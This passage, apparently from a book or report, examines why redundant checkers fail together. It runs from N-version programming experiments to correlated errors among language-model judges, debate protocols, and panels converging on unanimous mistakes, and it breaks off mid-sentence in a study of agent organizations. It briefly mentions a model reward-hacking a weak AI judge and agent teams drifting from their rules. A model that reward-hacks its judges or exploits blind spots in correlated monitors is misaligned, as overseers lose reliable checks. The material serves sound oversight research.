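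The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the inputs right.

The statistical test uses each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives the probability that no program fails on an input, and a similar calculation gives the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that two or more fail. In a million inputs, this should happen about 126 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. It actually happened 1,255 times, about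 ten times as often.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is 100.51 standard deviations. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases, which made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did. Students from different universities made some of the same mistakes, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several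 faults in common with others.

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The original paper had already acknowledged that it tested only one small problem and did not show that N-version programming is useless, only that calculations assuming independence can overstate its reliability. The count of 1,255 also includes inputs on which the failing programs gave different wrong answers, which a comparison could have caught.

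### Why separate work still produces shared failures

In the earlier example of three reviewers, a misleading summary made them all miss the same harmful actions. The students had no such summary, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that shared failures can occur without one. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those a population of programmers might write. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it, so θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

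If a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input with probability θ, two programs chosen separately both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over the inputs that the system will meet, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. If their failures were independent, they would fail together with probability (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input the system will meet is equally hard.

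Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.4 on the other 10%. A single program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9%, of inputs. If programs failed independently, two would fail together on 0.049², or 0.24%, of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.4², or 1.6%, and almost all of these failures are on the hard inputs. The same method gives the results for three programs.

| Event | If inputs differ in difficulty | If failures were independent |
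|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two of two fail | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Three of three fail | 0.64% | 0.012% |
| At least two of three fail | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The same table applies to reviewers if a failure means missing a harmful action. One reviewer misses 4.9% of harmful actions, and majority voting barely improves on that. When all three must approve, only 0.64% get through, which is far better but still over 50 times the rate expected if the reviewers failed independently.

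Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs can increase failures if most programs get the hard inputs wrong. With a θ of 0.6 on the hard inputs, one program fails on 6.9% of all inputs, a majority vote of three on 6.5%, and a majority vote of seven on 7.1%. As more programs are added, the rate approaches 10%, because the majority is wrong on nearly every hard input.

### The experiment with coding agents

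AI has made the extra programs easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The gap was wider within each language, with 419 joint failures compared with between 3 and 24 expected.

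The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the triangle is long and flat, a much smaller circle also contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several tools. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

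Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, over half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the trios still failed on some inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Both experiments used the same problem, so they don't show how often separately written software shares mistakes in general.

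### How alike the mistakes of language models are

In an agent organization, the redundant part is more often a reviewer than a program, and both the worker and the reviewer may be language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from more than 350 models on three datasets, two of them large collections of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

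This matters for review because a model that shares a worker's mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, weaker models scored higher than they deserved, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency when nine models graded free-form answers without a key. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

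Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more their answers overlap than their accuracy would produce. All nine models used as judges favored models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from exam questions. If the pattern holds for agents' work, replacing both the worker and the reviewer with more capable models would reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

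Two models could fail on the same questions but pick different wrong options, and comparing their answers would then show that at least one was wrong. Reviewers who can only approve or block have one wrong answer available in each case, so two who fail on the same case always agree. For such reviewers, the important measure is therefore whether they fail on the same cases.

### Counting effective votes

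In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases.

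A formula from survey research converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes. The average of n independent votes becomes steadier as n grows, because individual errors cancel out. If the errors are correlated, its variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would be equally steady:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

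Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report on a panel of three models from rival companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, that judged which of two answers was better 400 times. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the panel had 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, effective votes. A panel whose errors have an average correlation of ρ cannot exceed 1/ρ effective votes, however many judges it has.

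| Average correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Kohli's nine language-model judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation.

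Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A company that allows an action because every AI reviewer approved it would be relying on this kind of agreement. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the judges were scored against the majority opinion of a group of people. But the judges' errors were still highly correlated on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

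Kohli checked whether the models were failing on the same sentences that people found difficult. Human difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ measures difficulty for the population that does the work (here, the models). A sentence that people find easy can still mislead most models, and a manager who looks for hard cases by human standards will overlook it.

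The formula describes how steady an average is, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority is right. Their three-model panel had 1.4 effective votes and was right 93.3% of the time, while a panel of 11 judges that included weaker models had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. When the researchers altered the answer key so that one such group was often wrong, the measured correlation fell and the number of effective votes rose, even though the majority had become less reliable.

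Panels sometimes outperform their best member and sometimes do worse. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. They amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best one scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

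### The case for checkers of different kinds

The counterargument is that redundancy fails when the checkers are alike, and a designer can choose different ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, where the inputs most likely to cause failure depend on the method. They showed that such programs could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

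Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two checkers each miss 40% of the cases in a hard tenth and 1% of the rest, but that their hard tenths don't overlap. Each still misses 4.9% overall. In either hard tenth, both miss a case with probability 0.4 × 0.01, and elsewhere with probability 0.01 × 0.01. Together they miss about 0.09% of all cases, compared with 0.24% for independent checkers and 1.6% for two with the same hard tenth. The improvement comes entirely from their different weaknesses, since neither checker is more accurate than before.

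Using models from different companies is the easiest way to seek such differences, but the results are uneven. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Kohli found almost no difference between the two, and the most closely correlated pair of models were from competitors, Anthropic and Google. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one, but that their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable models. Adding small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5% on general questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on questions about safety. Small models make many more errors, so they may be more useful for flagging cases than for deciding them.

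Executed tests differ more fundamentally from a model's judgment because they run the program, so they can't be fooled, as a reviewer can, by code that only looks right. They do miss any bug that their inputs don't trigger. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct, then replaced each model's vote in turn with the result of a partial set of tests. Across 291 programs, this changed 8 of 2,037 verdicts, and all eight changes were corrections.

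Eight is a small number because one vote out of seven changes the result only when the panel is split four to three. After the models had seen one another's verdicts, nearly every split disappeared and the tests changed nothing. It would be better to let a failed test block the program whatever the reviewers think, without letting a passed test approve it. Fixed rules can work the same way. A rule that refuses every command to delete a customer database will stop an agent even when the agent's explanation is persuasive, but it will also block legitimate deletions and miss dangers its author did not foresee.

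People are the remaining alternative, and their errors seem to be less correlated than those of models. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same questions, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. This comparison somewhat favors people, because their own majority defined the correct answers. It also doesn't measure how closely people's errors match those of models, which is what matters when one checks the other.

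Nelu Radpour's *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that the errors of people and language models overlap only weakly, because people get tired, overlook what is beside the task they are concentrating on, or become used to small violations, and a language model does none of these. The paper's figures, including the 6% of hazards that a person and an AI would both miss, come from multiplying assumed miss rates. In another of its examples, a tired person misses half of all hazards and an AI misses 30%, so both miss 15%. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the errors are independent, which is the point in dispute, and Radpour did not measure any pair of checkers.

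The argument still holds if the errors are partly correlated. If a person misses 20% of problems and an AI misses 30%, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises the share that both miss from 6% to about 10%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 13%. Both figures are still below the 20% that the person misses alone. The AI becomes useless only when it misses everything the person misses. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI.

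The paper cites medical measurements in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that pairing a person with an AI can help. But more than half of the errors remained, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the AI made the same mistakes as the doctors or the doctors ignored correct advice.

Companies can measure how often their own checkers miss the same harmful actions. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers, rather than assuming that separate designs will fail independently, look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. A company could similarly plant harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work and record which ones several checkers miss. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 cases, but the judges in question were wrong about a third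 of the time. If each checker misses only 1% of harmful actions, it will miss about two of 200 planted ones, too few to show how much the checkers' misses overlap.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. Even for a much looser standard, such as 95% confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than one harmful action in 10,000, a company would have to plant about 30,000 varied and realistic harmful actions and find that at least one checker caught each of them.

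## Debate among language models: how long disagreement lasts

Checkers with different weaknesses could also correct one another's mistakes, so many systems built from language models let the checkers read one another's answers before deciding. Researchers call this "debate", but they use the word for two procedures that treat disagreement in opposite ways.

In one form of debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the other form, multi-agent debate, in 2023 to make models' answers more accurate. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

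An assigned opponent keeps its position to the end because its job is to win, and a judge who has taken neither side makes the decision. A panel member has to give the best answer it can. Its colleagues' answers are evidence about which answer is best, so switching to the majority is often reasonable, and if every member does this, the panel ends with a single opinion. However, an assigned opponent, like a devil's advocate, would object to any answer, so its reasons can help but the fact that it objects cannot.

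### Opponents before a judge

The 2018 proposal is attractive because the judge doesn't have to find the answer or even check all of it. Suppose one model claims that a company's accounts balance and its opponent disagrees. The opponent names the page with the mistake, the first model defends that page, the opponent narrows the dispute to one entry, and the judge checks a single receipt.

*The Oversight Game* gives the formal result that, if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the range of questions the judge can settle depends on the number of rounds, which must be allowed to grow with the size of the problem. The result also assumes that the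 judge gets the last step right, but real judges make mistakes.

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) showed a text to the debaters but not to the judge, and found that debate made both human and AI judges more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. The debaters may therefore have helped mostly by finding the right passage.

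For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technical subjects. They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, with three turns each. Debate clearly helped people, raising the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have scored 50%. When a single model argued for one statement, which could be the false one, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

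AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger AI judges already knew most of the facts, so the debaters had little to add.

Elasky and colleagues changed the design to make objections informative by leaving a critic free to agree or disagree with another model's proposed solution. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The rate of false approvals in those pairings fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of false rejections stayed about the same.

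In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model. It had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This resembles the social shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

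Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the judge's score. A company that wants an opponent for its coding agent can therefore start with one independent critique, which costs much less than a full debate. Before relying on the critique, the company should test whether the critic finds errors that the judge misses and whether the judge still checks for itself.

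Several rounds may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. It reports that a Gemini model trained on mathematics without a critic soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic was added, the judge stayed accurate and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. However, unless the training constrains the critic, it can learn to fool the judge instead.

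### Why discussion adds little to a vote

Multi-agent debate could improve an answer by using several models and by letting them talk. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these two effects by comparing nine forms of discussion with a plain vote on the models' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one copy, 73.8% for the best form of discussion, and 76.9% for the plain vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

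Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose each agent's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and the agent answers by drawing at random. It then adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers it sees, including its own. On average three of those answers are right, so the expected share of balls for the right answer is

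(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%,

exactly what it was before. The same holds in every later round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale: the expected next value always equals the present one.

The share can still change a lot within a single panel. If all five first answers are right, it rises to 11 of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 of 15, or 47%, and the next answers are more likely to be wrong. Over many questions, the shifts toward and away from the right answer cancel out.

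Discussion can, however, make the panel's vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the panel is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent. The loss was larger than this reasoning predicts when Qwen models were tested on simple arithmetic problems. A vote among five copies was right 99% of the time, but after two rounds of open discussion the panel was right 76% of the time, less than the 81% of a single copy.

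The argument assumes that a right answer moves the other agents no more than a wrong one does. If right answers come with better arguments, and the agents can recognize better arguments, average accuracy should rise. Choi and colleagues simulated an ideal version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Over five rounds of open discussion, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 83%, well above the plain vote. But this version requires knowing the right answers in advance. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead, discussion raised accuracy to at most 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

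Logic puzzles are well suited to discussion because an agent can check whether another agent's argument is valid. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which each player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three different models first proposed a role for every player, then argued about one player at a time and revised their answers. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

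These gains are far larger than the urn model allows. Some may come from extra work rather than talking, because the procedure makes each agent reason about every player again. Wu and colleagues varied six features of the debate but did not test agents that repeated the same steps alone. A stronger model also broke ties, which may account for some of the gains.

Even on these puzzles, agents in a mistaken majority rarely corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6% of cases. These reversals still contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change.

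### Seven judges before and after one round

Besides relying on a panel's accuracy, an overseer can use its disagreements as a sign that a case may need a closer look. In the experiment with seven AI judges described earlier, Shu measured what happens to those disagreements over repeated rounds. The judges, from seven providers, first gave separate verdicts on 600 short programs. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, without names, and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning.

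The table covers the 291 programs on which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round. The last column shows how many decisions changed when test results replaced each judge's vote in turn.

| Stage | Unanimous panels | Panels split 4 to 3 | Judges' verdicts that changed | Decisions that the test vote changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 10 | – | 8 |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 0 |
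| After round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

Over the same three rounds, the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. The test vote's eight corrections also come from only two programs. Each program had four mistaken judges, and replacing any one of them was enough to correct the result, so each program counts as four corrections.

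When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes were toward the verdict that most of the other judges had given, based on the 323 programs with readable verdicts through the first round. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 of the 291 programs, and in 16 of those cases at least one judge dissented. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Anyone who then reviewed only the disputed programs would find none of the wrong verdicts.

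Still, dissent alone had been a poor guide to whether the majority was wrong on these programs. At least one judge dissented on about 176 of them, and the majority was wrong on 9% of those, compared with 7% of the unanimous ones. Close votes were more informative. Before discussion, the judges had split four to three on 98 of all 600 programs, and the majority was wrong on about 35% of these, compared with 15% of the rest. A person who read only those 98 would find about 34 errors, roughly twice as many as in 98 programs picked at random.

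Most of these close cases dropped out of the study. Shu excluded a program as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which happened mainly with programs that divided the panel. Of the 277 programs Shu excluded in the first round, 31.1% had split the panel four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The panel's first verdicts were right 70.8% of the time on the excluded programs and 92.0% of the time on the rest.

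One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in the first round, but again on only about half of the programs. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a panel settles fairly easy cases, but not whether the judges would have agreed as quickly on the hard ones, where an overseer most needs the warning.

### What makes the judges agree

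The judges might have agreed because their colleagues' arguments convinced them. Shu tested this by repeating the first round with less information and comparing the results on 280 programs. Before the second verdict, 43.2% of the panels were unanimous.

| What each judge received before its second verdict | Unanimous panels | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
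| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts without reasons | about 90% | 91.5% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges reconsidered without learning anything about one another. Models with similar tendencies may converge on a second look, though Shu's experiment doesn't establish the reason. Random verdicts produced slightly less agreement than no verdicts because they pulled panels in arbitrary directions, with about 90% of the judges' changes following the random majority. The real reasons added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of the bare verdicts, and some of that may come from the longer prompt rather than persuasion.

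Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, also compared discussion with solitary reflection, using panels of three copies of a small model. Discussion made much more difference than it had in Shu's experiment. Among panels that started out divided, between 94% and 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of solitary reflection. In Shu's experiment, a single solitary look increased the number of unanimous panels by about 71% of the number of divided panels.

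Differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap. Shu's judges chose between only two verdicts, and most of the programs were correct, so a shared leaning toward "correct" would be enough to make them agree. Batra's panels faced a wider range of questions, many with more than two options.

Batra and colleagues also studied how another agent's message changes an agent's answer. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them respond before writing any reasoning. In 48.5% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave the new answer that it would later defend. When agents reflected alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. An overseer who reads the log may therefore find a careful explanation that the agent wrote after settling on its answer.

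The agents still responded to arguments. In the Qwen model, 69% of the influence of a colleague's message came from its reasoning and the rest from the bare answer. When the researchers relabeled a colleague's text as the agent's own earlier opinion, without changing the wording, the agent gave it much more weight.

### Unanimous mistakes

The same experiment measured how often a panel unanimously gave a wrong answer, which is the worst outcome for an overseer who uses agreement as a sign of safety. The figures cover questions that had a known answer and received a readable reply from every agent.

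| Model | Change in accuracy compared with the first vote | Change in unanimous mistakes compared with solitary reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

In 1,000 such questions, the Qwen panel's majority would be right about 12 more times after discussion than in its first vote. But the panel would also be unanimously wrong about 31 more times than if its members had reflected alone. If a company automatically carries out whatever all three agents approve, the increase in unanimous errors matters more to its safety than the improvement in majority votes.

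When panels that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they adopted the majority's view in 73% to 83% of cases. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes on questions that had originally divided them, or about as much as a single reviewer. After solitary reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

Requiring agreement can reduce accuracy and make dissenters give in more often. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge changed its answer 53.8% of the time and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy was low from the beginning because the judges had instructions to start from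 opposite beliefs.

### Groups that improved by talking

The best evidence for discussion comes from groups of different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted a procedure that had worked with people. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave an answer, then chatted in groups of three, using messages of about seven words, until they agreed or reached ten rounds. Each model then gave a final answer privately.

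In the first study, the models looked at photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks and estimated the number of disks. The groups' agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates. The improvement was reliable but modest, with a typical error shrinking from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them talk also helped, though less.

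In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 10. The conference had accepted half of the papers for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Again, the groups' agreed ratings predicted the conference's decisions better than the average of their members' first ratings, and the members' private ratings also improved.

In both studies, the gain disappeared when the group was three copies of one model. That fits the result of Choi and colleagues, whose panels were mostly copies, and it suggests one reason the urn argument doesn't apply to mixed groups. If the members differ in ability and the better ones stick to their answers, the group moves toward the better answer. However, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that the best single model beat the mixed group in both studies. The best model was Google's for the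 jars and Anthropic's for the papers, and nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

The form of the answer may also matter. Someone who guesses 400 disks can move to 300 after hearing a good reason, and the group can settle on a number that no member first proposed. A reviewer who must approve or block an action can only keep that decision or reverse it.

Carro and colleagues also found an advantage for mixed panels on questions with two possible answers. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time. In the panels of copies, minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had also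 given the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

Mixing models is evidently not enough by itself. Shu's seven judges were all different models and barely became more accurate, though they started at 91.8% and so had less room to improve. Discussion can also improve a group's answers while ending its disagreement. In the second study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, every group reached agreement, and on 82 of the 100 papers the members' private ratings afterward matched the agreed rating exactly. The overseer gets a somewhat better answer but no longer sees which papers divided the group.

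Disagreement can last longer under other instructions. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gave roles to three models from different companies: one was a cautious auditor who resists conformity, one weighed the evidence evenly, and one looked for unconventional solutions. After two rounds of debate, the panel was still split two to one on 39.1% of 1,754 questions. The roles probably contributed to this, and the questions, which came from six tests, may have too.

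In about a quarter of those splits, the lone dissenter was right, but these cases are hard to identify. When He and colleagues asked another language model to read each debate and overrule the majority where necessary, only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, so it did more harm than good. They also tested a small statistical program whose inputs included how often the agents changed their minds and whether the dissenter offered new evidence, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

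### Collecting and checking answers before discussion

The practical lesson is mostly about the order of steps in a review. Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a payment system and seven AI reviewers examine it. The reviewers should first vote without seeing one another's verdicts, and the system should store those verdicts where no later round can overwrite them. The system should then run the tests and, if the vote is close, send the change to a person. Any discussion among the reviewers should come only after these steps.

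This order adds almost no expense, because the reviewers have to give a first verdict anyway. With seven reviewers and three rounds of discussion, 21 of the 28 model calls are for discussion, so stopping after the first verdicts would save money. The system should not ask reviewers to double-check their work before it stores their verdicts, because a second look alone removed most of the disagreement in Shu's experiment.

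Discussion is more promising when the reviewers are different models and the answer is an estimate, such as how long a repair will take. Even then, the company can keep the reviewers' answers from before and after the discussion. If a reviewer objected at first and later withdrew the objection, the person in charge can read it and decide whether the others answered it or merely outnumbered the reviewer. Requiring the reviewers to agree would discourage the objections that this person needs to see.

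The same order may suit human reviewers. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion took time without improving their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Combining individual judgments by vote, with more weight for confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

Having reviewers answer separately before they debate cannot reveal a mistake they all make. In Shu's experiment, all seven judges were wrong about eight of the 291 programs before seeing one another's verdicts. Catching such errors requires a check that can block an action on its own, or a person who sometimes examines work that nobody has questioned.

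## A simulated consultancy and software team staffed by AI agents

The panels in the debate experiments only answered questions. Agents in a company would divide up a project, write to one another and deliver one result, and any of them could object along the way. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argued, without experiments, that models could cause harm together even if each one followed the rules. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same 12 tasks to groups of agents and to single agents.

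Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and trains them to follow a published constitution describing how they should behave. The researchers count departures from it as misalignment and do not try to settle whether the agents behaved ethically in any broader sense.

### How the two organizations worked

The first organization was a consultancy that answered requests from simulated clients. Managers oversaw the work, specialists analyzed topics such as costs, and interns did single tasks such as searching the web. In every round the agents emailed others on their contact lists, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues based the ten requests on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, including discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests.

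The second organization was a software team. A project manager split each job into tickets and assigned them to coding agents, which worked on a shared set of files. Each coder then asked another coder to review its work, and the reviewer could approve it or reject it with comments. This review step built redundancy into the team. The team worked on two programs, one that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

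For comparison, one agent running on the same model did each task alone. In the consulting tasks, it also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so both the team and the single agent considered several roles. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

Seven models from different companies graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and, separately, on eight ethical criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers instead ran the finished programs on new data and counted views, false articles, costs and missed patients. They then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

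### How a news program came to favor false articles

The news program had to choose 50 articles that would together attract more than five million views. Less than 5% of the articles, or at most two, could be misinformation. The researchers had given the false articles more views on average, so the two goals conflicted. The agents could discover this conflict only by working on the task.

In one run, the single agent gave each article the score

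engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

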